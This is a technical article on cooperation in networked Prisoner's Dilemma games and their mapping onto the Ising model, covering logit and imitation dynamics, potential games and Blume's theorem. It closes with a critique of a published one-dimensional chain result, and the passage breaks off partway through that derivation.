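# Cooperation in repeated and networked Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with the Ising model

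## The Prisoner's Dilemma, networks of players and the Ising model

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two cooperators earn more than two defectors. Biologists, economists and social scientists use the game to study how cooperation can survive among individuals who pursue their own advantage. Physicists came to it later, through its resemblance to magnetism. A large population in which everybody picks one of two options is much like a magnet in which every atom points one of two ways, and the Ising model of such magnets is well understood. How closely the game matches the model depends largely on how the players revise their choices. The match is mathematically exact for some populations, but for others it is loose and results about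 magnets carry over badly.

### One round between two players

The game dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). Albert Tucker later added the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and promises each of them freedom if he confesses and the other stays silent. The suspects cooperate with each other by staying silent and defect by confessing.

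Four payoffs define the game. Two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. When only one player defects, the defector takes the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. A common choice is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives one player these earnings:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
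|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 1 more if the partner defects. A player can therefore choose without guessing what the partner will do.

The usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. If both players cooperate, either can go from 3 points to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection gives the pair a total of 2 points, while mutual cooperation would give them 6. That is also the highest total they could average over many rounds, since taking turns exploiting each other would give them only 5 points a round.

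Two special cases are common in the literature because they have fewer parameters. In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, so R = b − c, T = b, S = −c and P = 0. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates this with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks, where c is the donor's cost of giving blood and b is the recipient's benefit. Defecting saves a player exactly c, whatever the partner does. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, the gain from defecting is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. This difference becomes a coupling between neighbours when the game is written in terms of spins.

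The weak Prisoner's Dilemma sets R = 1 and P = S = 0, so only T, which exceeds 1, can vary. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, gives two defectors a tiny positive payoff and then lets it shrink to zero, with the stated aim of keeping the game as simple as possible. In the weak game, a player facing a defector earns 0 either way and so has no reason to prefer defection. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator cannot gain by switching and the defector would lose by it, so this outcome is an equilibrium, as is mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes mutual defection as the only equilibrium of weak dilemmas too, but this is false when P = S.

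### Who meets whom

The payoffs alone do not settle what a population will do. It also matters whether players meet strangers, old partners or neighbours.

In a well-mixed population everybody meets everybody else at random, for one round at a time. Let ρ be the fraction of cooperators. With the payoffs above, a cooperator earns 3ρ on average and a defector earns 5ρ + (1 − ρ), or 1 + 4ρ, so defectors are always ahead, by 1 + ρ. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, let each strategy spread according to how far its earnings exceed the population's average, which leads to the replicator equation:

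dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ) × (cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff)

Here the right-hand side is −ρ(1 − ρ)(1 + ρ). It is negative as long as the population has both cooperators and defectors, so cooperation dies out even if 99% of players start as cooperators.

When a player meets the same partner repeatedly, defecting against a cooperator still gains 2 in that round, but the partner can respond in the next. In tit-for-tat, for example, the partner copies the player's previous move. The player can easily lose more than 2 over a few rounds of mutual punishment.

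On a network, each player plays only with a fixed set of neighbours, and the player's payoff is the sum over these games. The network may be a chain, a square lattice, or something closer to a map of real acquaintances. Neighbours meet repeatedly, but in the standard lattice models players have no memory of past moves. Each player either cooperates with all neighbours or defects against all of them until the next strategy revision, so retaliation cannot explain any cooperation that survives. The network lets cooperators form clusters in which they collect R from each other, while a defector surrounded by other defectors collects only P from each neighbour.

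Cooperation is emergent when local rules lead a population to settle at some rate of cooperation, even though defecting is each member's best choice in a single round. Nobody picks the rate, and no central authority enforces it. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, count explaining this kind of spontaneous cooperation among the most important tasks of game theory. Given the rules, one can calculate the rate or at least simulate it. A rate above zero is not interesting in itself, because players who choose by coin toss cooperate half the time on any network and at any payoffs. The interesting cases are those where cooperation exceeds what random choice alone would produce, or where it changes abruptly as the payoffs or the noise change.

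### The Ising model

Abrupt changes of that sort are what the Ising model explains for magnets. Picture a sheet of graph paper with a small arrow at every crossing, pointing up or down. Each arrow is a spin, written s = +1 for up and s = −1 for down. The energy of the whole sheet is

H = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ

where the first sum runs over linked pairs of neighbours and the second over all spins. The coupling J measures how strongly neighbours favour matching. If J is positive, a matching pair lowers the energy by J and a mismatched pair raises it by the same amount, and if J is negative neighbours favour pointing opposite ways. The field h tilts every spin towards up when it is positive and towards down when it is negative.

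De Oliveira (2025) stresses in *Origins of the Ising model* that the model's definition includes, besides the energy H, a probability for every arrangement of the spins, proportional to exp(−βH). Here β is the inverse of the noise, which in a magnet is the temperature. When β is large, the sheet spends nearly all its time in arrangements of the lowest energy, and when β is zero, every arrangement is equally likely. The magnetisation m is the fraction of up spins minus the fraction of down spins. If up stands for cooperation, the cooperating fraction is (1 + m)/2, so half the population cooperates when m = 0 and nobody does when m = −1.

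When h is zero, nothing favours up over down. At high noise the arrows are a disordered mix of up and down, and m is close to zero. As the noise slowly falls, it may reach a sharp threshold below which most of the arrows line up in one direction and stay that way. This change is called a phase transition. Strictly speaking, it requires an infinitely large system, but a large finite one comes close.

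Wilhelm Lenz proposed the model in 1920 and gave it to a student, Ernst Ising, who solved it for spins in a row. The answer, published in 1925, was a disappointment: Ising, in *Contribution to the Theory of Ferromagnetism*, found no magnetism without an outside field. In the notation used here, the magnetisation of a long chain is

m = sinh(βh) / √(sinh²(βh) + exp(−4βJ))

and as h shrinks to zero so does m, at every level of noise above zero. The reason is easy to see. To reverse every spin to the right of some point, a chain has to break only one link, at an energy cost of 2J, no matter how many spins lie beyond it. Any noise at all will produce such breaks here and there, and over a long enough distance they destroy the agreement.

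Ising then argued, wrongly, that a three-dimensional block would fail in the same way. In two dimensions, a patch of reversed spins must break links all along its border, so large patches require a lot of energy and are rare when the noise is low. Rudolf Peierls used this idea in 1936 to show that the two-dimensional lattice does order. Onsager (1944), in *Crystal Statistics. I. A Two-Dimensional Model with an Order-Disorder Transition*, then solved the two-dimensional model exactly for zero field. With the same coupling in both directions, the transition occurs where sinh(2βJ) = 1, or where the noise 1/β is about 2.27 times J.

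The square lattice has a phase transition at non-zero noise, but a short-range chain does not. De Oliveira concludes that two states per unit and interactions between neighbours are enough to produce long-range order, given at least two dimensions. This result makes the model attractive to people who study societies. But a magnet has one energy for all its spins, whereas a game has a separate payoff for every player, and Szabó and Fáth point out that players trying to improve their own payoffs keep changing the payoffs available to others. Whether one function can represent all those payoffs depends equally on the game and on how players revise their choices.

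### Two rules for changing one's mind

The Ising energy does not specify how spins flip. In 1963, Roy Glauber proposed a rule that picks a spin at random and flips it with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔE)), where ΔE is the energy change the flip would cause. Mullick and Sen (2025), in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*, describe how the same step can represent a person reconsidering a yes-or-no choice, with temperature reinterpreted as noise. Most work on games uses one of two rules of this general form.

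Under the logit rule, a randomly chosen player works out what each option would earn against the neighbours' present choices. Call these amounts u(C) for cooperating and u(D) for defecting. The player then cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(C) − u(D)]))

and otherwise defects. Szabó and Fáth credit the rule to the economist Lawrence Blume. In the populations that Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studied, each player deals directly with only a few others, but chains of such dealings connect any two players.

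Under the imitation rule, often called the Fermi rule, a randomly chosen player i picks one neighbour j at random and compares earnings. If π(i) and π(j) are the total payoffs that the two have just collected from their own neighbours, i copies j's choice with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[π(j) − π(i)]))

Papers on imitation usually write the noise as K = 1/β. The probability of copying never reaches zero, so a player occasionally copies someone who earns less. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) treats this as a mistake that the rule allows.

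The logit rule compares what one player would earn by cooperating or defecting, while the imitation rule compares the current earnings of two players, who have different neighbours. The rules are easy to confuse because their formulas trace the same S-shaped curve.

The logit and imitation rules can lead to opposite choices. Take a square lattice on which everyone has four neighbours, with cooperators filling the left half, defectors the right, and a straight edge between them. A defector on the edge has one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones, and earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. The cooperator just across the edge has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting one, and earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9. If the edge defector gets a chance to revise, the logit rule compares 8 for defecting with 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3 for cooperating, so the player should keep defecting. Under the imitation rule,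 if the player happens to look across the edge, the player compares 8 with the cooperator's 9 and should switch to cooperation. The imitation rule doesn't take account of the player's payoff after switching, which will be 3.

With β = 1, these are the chances that a player ends up cooperating after one revision:

| Player who revises | Logit rule | Imitation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Defector on the edge | 0.7% | 18% |
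| Cooperator on the edge | 0.09% | 93% |
| Cooperator with four cooperating neighbours | 0.03% | 100% |
| Defector with four defecting neighbours | 1.8% | 0% |

The 18% is low only because the edge defector looks at its one cooperating neighbour just a quarter of the time. When it does, it copies that neighbour with a probability of 73%.

The logit column never rises above one half because, if n of a player's four neighbours cooperate, defecting earns 4 + n more than cooperating. A logit player therefore favours defection in every neighbourhood, most strongly when all its neighbours cooperate. Imitation can favour cooperation, because a cooperator with many cooperating neighbours may earn more than a defector with few. But as the bottom row shows, an imitator surrounded by defectors has only defectors to copy. Once a population has no cooperators left, logit players still sometimes cooperate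 by chance, but imitators never do. All-defect is therefore an absorbing state under imitation, one that the dynamics cannot leave, and so is all-cooperate.

The logit rule is Glauber's rule with a gain in payoff in place of a drop in energy, which makes it the natural link to the Ising model. Hauert and Szabó warn against reading the imitation rule the same way, although it looks similar. Imitators change strategy only along the borders between cooperators and defectors, and they pursue their own payoff regardless of the effect on the population, whereas a Glauber flip that lowers the energy around one spin also lowers the total energy. Logit players must also know the payoff table and their neighbours' choices, while imitators need only see what one neighbour does and earns.

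*Role-separating ordering in social dilemmas controlled by topological frustration* (Amaral, Perc and colleagues, 2017) simulated the imitation and logit rules on lattices of 100 by 100 players, using the weak Prisoner's Dilemma and a noise of K = 0.1. As the temptation T rose, cooperation dropped steeply at nearly the same point under both rules. Past that drop, the logit rule maintained a minimum level of cooperation however large T became, but imitation did not.

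That floor is somewhat suspect, because in the weak game a player with four defecting neighbours earns 0 from either choice. The logit rule therefore makes half of those players cooperate, and they lose nothing by doing so. For very large T, the approximate equation that Amaral and colleagues derived for the average cooperating fraction ρ reduces to ρ = (1 − ρ)⁴/2 on the square lattice, which gives about 20% cooperation from indifference alone. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the same player would lose 4 points by cooperating, and the floor would fall towards zero as the noise decreased.

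## Translating payoffs into spin couplings

The logit rule is Glauber's rule with payoffs in place of energies, so translating the game into an Ising model only requires a coupling J and a field h for which a player's gain from switching strategies always equals the drop in energy from flipping the corresponding spin.

### From four payoffs to two parameters

*Ising model versus normal form game* (Galam and Walliser, 2009) works out this translation for two players and two spins. Each column of the payoff table holds the two payoffs a player can choose between, given what the partner does. Adding 10 to both entries of a column would raise the player's payoff whenever the partner picked that column, but the better choice would still be better by the same margin, so the Nash equilibria do not change.

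The useful number to subtract is each column's average. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the averages are (R + T)/2 = 4 and (S + P)/2 = 0.5, which leaves:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | (R − T)/2 = −1 | (S − P)/2 = −0.5 |
| Player defects | (T − R)/2 = 1 | (P − S)/2 = 0.5 |

The two entries in a column now differ only in sign, and spins have the same property. Let s be the player's spin and s′ the partner's, with +1 for cooperation and −1 for defection. The energy of the first spin is −Jss′ − hs. Players maximise payoffs and spins minimise energy, so the quantity to match with the payoff is Jss′ + hs:

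| | s′ = +1 | s′ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| s = +1 | J + h | −J + h |
| s = −1 | −J − h | J − h |

The tables agree if J + h = (R − T)/2 and J − h = (P − S)/2. Adding these equations gives J, and subtracting them gives h:

J = (R − T + P − S)/4

h = (R − T + S − P)/4

An earlier passage of Galam and Walliser's paper has different prefactors, but only the division by 4 fits their payoff tables. Sarkar and Benjamin (2018) reach the same two formulas in *Emergence of Cooperation in the thermodynamic limit*.

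For the running example, J = (3 − 5 + 1 − 0)/4 = −0.25 and h = (3 − 5 + 0 − 1)/4 = −0.75. Cooperating earns this player 2 points less than defecting if the partner cooperates, and 1 point less if the partner defects. The average difference, −1.5, equals 2h, so h measures how well cooperation does against a partner who cooperates with probability 1/2. The coupling J measures how much the partner's choice matters. When the partner switches from defecting to cooperating, cooperation's advantage changes from −1 to −2, and this change equals 4J. J is negative because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, so these players have some incentive to differ from their neighbours.

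Changing one payoff at a time shows what each one controls:

| Change | J | h |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| R rises from 3 to 4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| T rises from 5 to 6 | −0.5 | −1 |
| P rises from 1 to 2 | 0 | −1 |
| S rises from 0 to 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.625 |

A one-point increase in the reward R raises both parameters by a quarter of a point, and a one-point increase in the temptation T lowers both by the same amount. The parameters therefore depend on R and T only through the difference R − T. Changing either P or S moves the two parameters in opposite directions.

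In any Prisoner's Dilemma, the field h is negative and larger in magnitude than the coupling J, whatever the sign of J. This follows because T > R makes J + h negative and P > S makes J − h positive. Galam and Walliser's survey of two-spin games puts the Prisoner's Dilemma in this class, where the stronger field leaves a single equilibrium.

### What the subtraction removes

In the table with the averages removed, mutual defection gives each player 0.5 and mutual cooperation gives each −1. Mutual defection is still the equilibrium, but it is now better for both players than mutual cooperation, so the dilemma is gone. Galam and Walliser show that with the ordinary Ising energy, this happens whenever mutual defection is the only equilibrium for two spins.

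They repair this with an extra term that depends only on the partner's spin, which they label "altruistic". Writing its coefficient as a, a player's full payoff is

Jss′ + hs + as′ + constant

where a = (R + T − S − P)/4 and the constant is the average of the four payoffs. In the running example a is 1.75 and the constant is 2.25. A defector facing a cooperator then gets 0.25 + 0.75 + 1.75 + 2.25 = 5, as it should. The altruistic term is the largest of the three that vary, but the player has no influence over it, since only the partner can change s′. A logit player therefore ignores it. It has no counterpart in a magnet either, and Galam and Walliser show that no single energy can include it and still give both players the right incentives.

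Removing the column averages doesn't change behavior under the logit rule at any level of noise, because the rule uses only the gap within a column. It can change behavior under imitation. In the earlier example of a straight edge on a square lattice, the edge cooperator earned 9 and the edge defector 8. Without the column averages they would earn −3.5 and 2.5, and the defector would have no reason to copy the cooperator. Imitators respond to the part of the payoff that the Ising model leaves out, which is why cooperation among them can exceed the limit derived below.

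### One potential for everybody

The economists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley identified the games in which a single function can replace all the players' separate payoffs. This function, called a potential, depends on everyone's choices. When one player alone switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff, regardless of how the switch affects the other players' payoffs.

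Monderer and Shapley also supplied a test. Let two players take turns switching until they are back where they started, and add up what each gained or lost by their own moves. If a potential exists, the total must be zero, because the potential has returned to its starting value. They proved that checking loops of four steps is enough. In the running example, starting from mutual cooperation:

1. The first player defects and gains T − R = 2.
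2. The second player defects and gains P − S = 1.
3. The first player goes back to cooperating and loses 1.
4. The second player goes back to cooperating and loses 2.

The total is zero for any values of T, R, P and S, because the second pair of moves undoes the first. Szabó and Borsos (2015) conclude in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* that every symmetric two-strategy game has a potential.

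For one linked pair, we can set the potential to 0 when one player cooperates and the other defects. If the defector switches to cooperation, that player's payoff goes from T to R, so two cooperators have a potential of R − T. If the cooperator switches instead, that player's payoff goes from S to P, so two defectors have a potential of P − S.

| Linked pair | Potential | Running example | Combined payoff |
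|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | R − T | −2 | 6 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Two defectors | P − S | 1 | 2 |

The potential ranks the three pairs in the opposite order to their combined payoff. On a network, a population's potential is the sum over all links. Each link contributes at most P − S, and all of them contribute that much only when everybody defects. Universal defection therefore has the highest potential in any Prisoner's Dilemma, on any network, and corresponds to the magnet's lowest-energy state.

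Szabó and Borsos compare this with "fraternal" players, who split the income from each game equally, so that T and S are both replaced by their average, 2.5 in the running example. The formulas above then give the same coupling as before, J = −0.25, but a field of h = (R − P)/4 = 0.5, which favours cooperation. The conflict between private and common interest therefore affects the field rather than the coupling. Universal cooperation now has the highest potential, as it does whenever 2R exceeds T + S.

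### Blume's theorem

Lawrence Blume proved in 1993 that if players in a potential game revise their strategies one at a time by the logit rule, the population settles into a Boltzmann distribution. The probability of any arrangement of cooperators and defectors is then proportional to exp(βV), where V is the arrangement's potential. The Ising model has the same distribution, with −H in place of V. Szabó and Borsos call Blume's result the most relevant application of potential games, because it lets game theorists use a century of results about magnets.

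The proof shows that moves between arrangements balance. If two arrangements differ only in one player's choice, then under the logit rule the chance of moving from the first to the second is exp(β × the player's gain) times the chance of moving back. In a potential game, the player's gain equals the rise in V. If the second arrangement is more probable than the first by that same factor, moves in the two directions are equally frequent. Since this holds for every such pair of arrangements, the distribution no longer changes.

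A two-player example shows this balance. With β = 1, the running example gives a weight of exp(−2) = 0.14 to mutual cooperation, 1 to each of the two mixed arrangements and exp(1) = 2.72 to mutual defection. Dividing by the total of 4.85 gives probabilities of 2.8%, 20.6% for each mixed arrangement, and 56%. The population moves from mutual defection to a particular mixed arrangement when one specific player is picked for revision and cooperates. Once picked, that player cooperates against a defector with a probability of 27%. The population moves back when the same player is picked and defects, which has a probability of 73% once the player is picked. Multiplying these by 56% and 20.6% respectively gives about 15% in each case, so moves in the two directions are equally frequent. Each player cooperates 23% of the time.

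Real people do not always revise their choices one at a time. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) studies what happens when all players revise at once. The long-run distribution changes, and in the two-player example mutual cooperation becomes twice as common, at 5.5%. But the average share of cooperators stays exactly the same, at 23%. Auletta and colleagues prove that the average is also unchanged on any bipartite network, meaning one whose players fall into two groups with links only between the groups. The square lattice is bipartite because it can be coloured like a chessboard. On other networks the averages can differ, by an amount that depends on the noise and on how far the network is from being bipartite.

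A second problem is that the Boltzmann distribution describes long-run behaviour, which some games take too long to reach. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2011) examines games in which players want to match each other. If every player is linked to every other and noise is low, the time to reach the distribution grows exponentially with the number of players. Meanwhile, the population stays close to whichever consensus it reached first. This is less of a problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best choice whatever the neighbours do, so there is no rival consensus in which the population can get stuck. For games of this kind, the 2012 paper gives an upper bound on the convergence time that does not grow as noise falls.

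### Why cooperators never become a majority

The formula for h came from a single pair. A player with k neighbours plays k games and feels a field of kh, as Zimmaro, Galam and Javarone (2024), in *Asymmetric games on networks*, show in extending the translation to networks. The advantage of cooperating over defecting becomes

u(C) − u(D) = 2kh + 2J × (sum of the neighbours' spins)

and this is also the drop in Ising energy when the spin turns from down to up. On the square lattice the running example has a field of −3 on every player. (Players on a chain have two neighbours, so their field is 2h, though Sarkar and Benjamin put h itself into the chain's magnetisation formula.)

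These facts limit how much cooperation the logit rule can produce. Take a finite population in which everybody has k neighbours:

1. Suppose first that the field is zero. Reversing every spin then leaves the energy unchanged, so each arrangement is exactly as probable as its mirror image. The average magnetisation m is therefore zero.
2. Now change the field. In a Boltzmann distribution, m rises with the field at a rate proportional to the variance of the total spin. A variance cannot be negative, so m can only rise when the field rises and fall when it falls.
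3. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the field is kh, which is negative. So m is below zero, and the cooperating fraction, (1 + m)/2, is below one half.

The sign of J plays no part in this, and neither does the level of noise, so long as β is above zero.

A more direct argument also covers networks where some players have more neighbours than others. A player who cooperates loses T − R against each cooperating neighbour and P − S against each defecting one, compared with defecting. Both losses are positive, so at every revision anyone with at least one neighbour cooperates with probability below one half, whatever the neighbours are doing. The average probability of cooperating therefore cannot exceed one half, however the players are linked.

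The same reasoning gives a range for the cooperation rate. On the square lattice with β = 0.1, a player in the running example cooperates with probability 31% if all four neighbours cooperate and 40% if all four defect, so the long-run rate must lie between these. Mean-field theory, a standard approximation that replaces each neighbour's spin with the population average, gives a rate of about 37%. With eight neighbours, the range drops to between 17% and 31%, because each player loses by cooperating in more games. Zimmaro and colleagues divide β by the average number of neighbours to remove this effect when they compare networks.

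All this cooperation is noise. It never exceeds what coin-tossing would produce, and it disappears as players become more accurate.

In the donation game the translation goes further. Substituting R = b − c, T = b, S = −c and P = 0 gives J = 0 and h = −c/2. Without a coupling, the neighbours' choices drop out of the logit rule altogether, and a player with k neighbours cooperates with probability

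1 / (1 + exp(βkc))

With c = 1, k = 4 and β = 0.1, this is 40%, whether the benefit b is 2 or 200. The benefit affects what players receive, but they cannot get more of it by cooperating, so it belongs entirely to the altruistic term. Each player behaves like an isolated spin in a field, and the lattice matters only because it determines how many times a cooperator pays c. Galam and Walliser's example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 0, also has J = 0, because defecting gains a player 2 whatever the partner does.

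The weak Prisoner's Dilemma is a boundary case for this argument. It has J = h = (1 − T)/4, and since P = S, two linked defectors have the same potential as a mixed pair. Universal defection therefore shares the highest possible potential with every other arrangement in which no two cooperators are neighbours, so lowering the noise does not remove the minimum level of cooperation that Amaral and colleagues found under the logit rule.

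### Which games behave like magnets

Szabó and Borsos class every symmetric two-strategy game on a network as equivalent to an Ising model, provided that payoffs add up over links and players revise by the logit rule or a close relative. (Their spin +1 stands for defection, so their h has the opposite sign.) They fix R = 1 and P = 0 and sort the games by T and S. Three kinds of order are possible on a square lattice when the noise is very low:

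| Low-noise state | Condition (R = 1, P = 0) | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody cooperates | T < 1 and S > T − 1 | Harmony game and half of the stag hunts |
| Everybody defects | S < 0 and T > 1 + S | Prisoner's Dilemma and the other stag hunts |
| Chessboard of cooperators and defectors | T > 1 and S > 0 | Hawk-dove game |

In a harmony game, cooperating is always the better choice. Players do best by matching their partner in a stag hunt, where R > T > P > S, and by differing in the hawk-dove game, where T > R > S > P. Like the hawk-dove game, the running example has a negative J, which on its own would favour a chessboard, but its field is too strong. A chessboard requires S > P, meaning that cooperating against a defector gives a higher payoff than defecting.

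The game that corresponds most closely to Onsager's magnet is a stag hunt with R + S = T + P, where the field h is zero. For example, R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 give h = 0 and J = 0.5, so Onsager's threshold on the square lattice is at a noise of about 1.13. Below this threshold, a large population settles on a majority of cooperators or a majority of defectors, and the payoffs do not determine which. Swapping the two largest payoffs, so that T = 4 and R = 3, turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma with h = −0.5 and J = 0, which has no transition. Onsager's solution does not apply to any Prisoner's Dilemma because it requires a zero field, and the field in a Prisoner's Dilemma is never zero.

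Zimmaro and colleagues show that a game on a connected network has a potential as long as every player has the same J, even if differences in their payoffs give them different fields. They apply this to a game in which everyone wants to match their neighbours but two groups prefer different options. When the groups are of equal size, their fields cancel, and on a fully connected network a majority can form for either option once noise is low enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the fields can't cancel because every player's field points towards defection.

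With a third strategy, there may be no potential. Szabó and Borsos show that this happens when the payoffs include a rock-paper-scissors component, in which each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the other. Players who keep switching to the winning strategy can then cycle through all three and gain at every step, which no single function can represent.

Physicists are still looking for results similar to Blume's theorem. Hiura, Koike and Kanazawa (2026), in *Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game*, study very large populations whose members incur a penalty for controlling their own changes of state. The stationary Nash equilibria again have the Boltzmann form, and when members favour matching, order appears continuously as noise falls. *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (2026) cites Chakraborty's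 *Analogies between phase transitions in potential games and quantum phase transitions* (2025), which extends the comparison to quantum systems.

Surveys of social physics cover the Prisoner's Dilemma in less detail. Mullick and Sen's review covers opinions, markets, segregation, language and epidemics, with a few paragraphs on games, and mentions the Prisoner's Dilemma only as a well-known example of a two-by-two game. They report that the Ising model reproduces every pattern of Nash equilibria, but leave out Galam and Walliser's finding that it cannot reproduce the dilemma. They justify the model more generally by arguing that people who interact tend to become more alike, which amounts to assuming a positive J. That is reasonable for opinions and languages, but J is zero in the donation game and negative with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

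## Cooperation on a one-dimensional chain of players

The Ising model with a field has a known exact solution on a chain, where each player has one neighbour on either side, but not on the square lattice. The physicists Sarkar and Benjamin put the game's J and h into that solution and concluded that cooperation emerges in an infinite population even though defection is the Nash equilibrium. The solution is correct for spins, but their version does not quite describe players who play both neighbours, and this difference accounts for their most striking result.

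### Solving the chain

Joining the two ends of a long chain to make a ring hardly changes anything and simplifies the calculation. The Boltzmann distribution gives each arrangement of spins a weight of exp(−βH). If each spin's field is split equally between its two links, this weight becomes a product with one factor per link:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | exp(β(J + h)) | exp(−βJ) |
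| Player defects | exp(−βJ) | exp(β(J − h)) |

The link weights form a two-by-two matrix called the transfer matrix. Multiplying it by itself sums over the two choices of the player shared by two neighbouring links. For example, the top-left entry of the product is the total weight of two links with cooperators at both outer ends, adding the case where the middle player cooperates to the case where they defect. The product of N copies covers a ring of N players. The first and last players in the product are the same person, so only the two diagonal entries count, and their sum is the total weight of all 2ᴺ arrangements.

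That sum equals λ₊ᴺ + λ₋ᴺ, where λ₊ and λ₋ are the matrix's eigenvalues:

λ± = exp(βJ) × [cosh(βh) ± √(sinh²(βh) + exp(−4βJ))]

In the running example with β = 1, they are 2.44 and −0.43. With only ten players, the second term is already less than a ten-millionth of the first, so for a long chain λ₊ is all that matters. The magnetisation is the rate at which ln λ₊ rises with h, divided by β:

m = sinh(βh) / √(sinh²(βh) + exp(−4βJ))

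With the running example's J = −0.25 and h = −0.75, the formula gives m = −0.45 at β = 1, so about 28% of players cooperate. This share falls to 19% at β = 2 and 7% at β = 5.

### A surprising effect of punishment

Sarkar and Benjamin vary the punishment P and report that lowering it from 1 to 0.5 increases the number of cooperators by 30%. Their formula gives these rates of cooperation:

| | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
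|---|---|---|---|
| P = 1 | 28% | 19% | 7% |
| P = 0.5 | 35% | 33% | 37% |

The 30% matches the rise in percentage points at β = 5. They also say that cooperation at P = 0.5 is 35% regardless of β, which is roughly right for this range. In a later version of the paper, *The emergence of Cooperation in the thermodynamic limit*, Benjamin and Sarkar (2018) changed this to 25% at β = 1, but the formula still gives 35%.

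The bottom row of the table is suspicious because slightly more players cooperate at β = 5 than at β = 1, even though defecting is always the better option and players at β = 5 choose the better option more reliably. As the noise falls further, the formula's cooperation rate at P = 0.5 rises towards one half.

J and h depend on the reward R and the temptation T only through R − T, so raising R and raising T must have equal and opposite effects on m. *Thermodynamic susceptibility as a measure of cooperative behavior in social dilemmas* (Benjamin and Dash, 2019) differentiates m with respect to each payoff and calls the result a susceptibility, by analogy with a magnet's response to a changing field. The paper's equations give equal and opposite susceptibilities for R and T, but its abstract reports that both are positive, meaning that raising either payoff would increase cooperation.

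With the running payoffs, the reward susceptibility is positive only when the noise 1/β is above about 1.37. Below that, in the formula, raising the temptation T increases cooperation and raising the reward reduces it. At β = 1, raising T from 5 to 6 increases cooperation from 27.7% to 30.2%. AIP Publishing's *Betrayal or Cooperation?* (2020), a press release about the paper, presents susceptibility as a way to find "the real drivers of cooperative behavior". That interpretation seems implausible at low noise, where it would make temptation a driver of cooperation.

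### Counting the field twice

As with the square lattice, we can check the formula by working out the range of possible cooperation rates. By cooperating rather than defecting, a player loses 2 in total if both neighbours defect and 4 if both cooperate. At β = 1, the logit rule turns these losses into cooperation probabilities of 12% and 2%. The rate for the whole chain must lie between them, so it cannot be 28%.

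The exact rate follows from the potential introduced earlier, which is R − T for a link between two cooperators, 0 for a mixed link and P − S for a link between two defectors. By Blume's theorem, the weight of an arrangement is again a product of one factor per link, but with a different table:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | exp(−β(T − R)) | 1 |
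| Player defects | 1 | exp(β(P − S)) |

Dividing every entry of the published table by exp(−βJ) gives mixed links a weight of 1, as in the table above, and doesn't change the probabilities. The entry for two defectors becomes exp(β(2J − h)). In the table above, the exponent is P − S = 2J − 2h for two defectors and R − T = 2J + 2h for two cooperators. The published table therefore has the right coupling but only half the field, which should be 2h for a player with two neighbours.

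Replacing h with 2h gives

m = sinh(2βh) / √(sinh²(2βh) + exp(−4βJ))

We can write the same thing in terms of the payoffs as m = −X / √(1 + X²), where

X = [exp(β(P − S)) − exp(−β(T − R))] / 2

A larger X means less cooperation. X increases with T and P and decreases with R and S, so each payoff now has the effect one would expect, at any level of noise. These are the cooperation rates at β = 1:

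| Payoffs | Field counted once | Field counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 27.7% | 10.5% |
| R raised to 4 | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| T raised to 6 | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| P raised to 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| P lowered to 0.5 | 35.0% | 19.8% |

Lowering P still increases cooperation, because it reduces what a player loses by cooperating next to defectors. But this effect now disappears at low noise. At β = 5 and P = 0.5, the cooperation rate is 0.7% rather than 37%.

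The high published figure comes from an alternating pattern of cooperators and defectors. With the field counted once, the exponent for a link between two defectors is β times

2J − h = [3(P − S) − (T − R)] / 4

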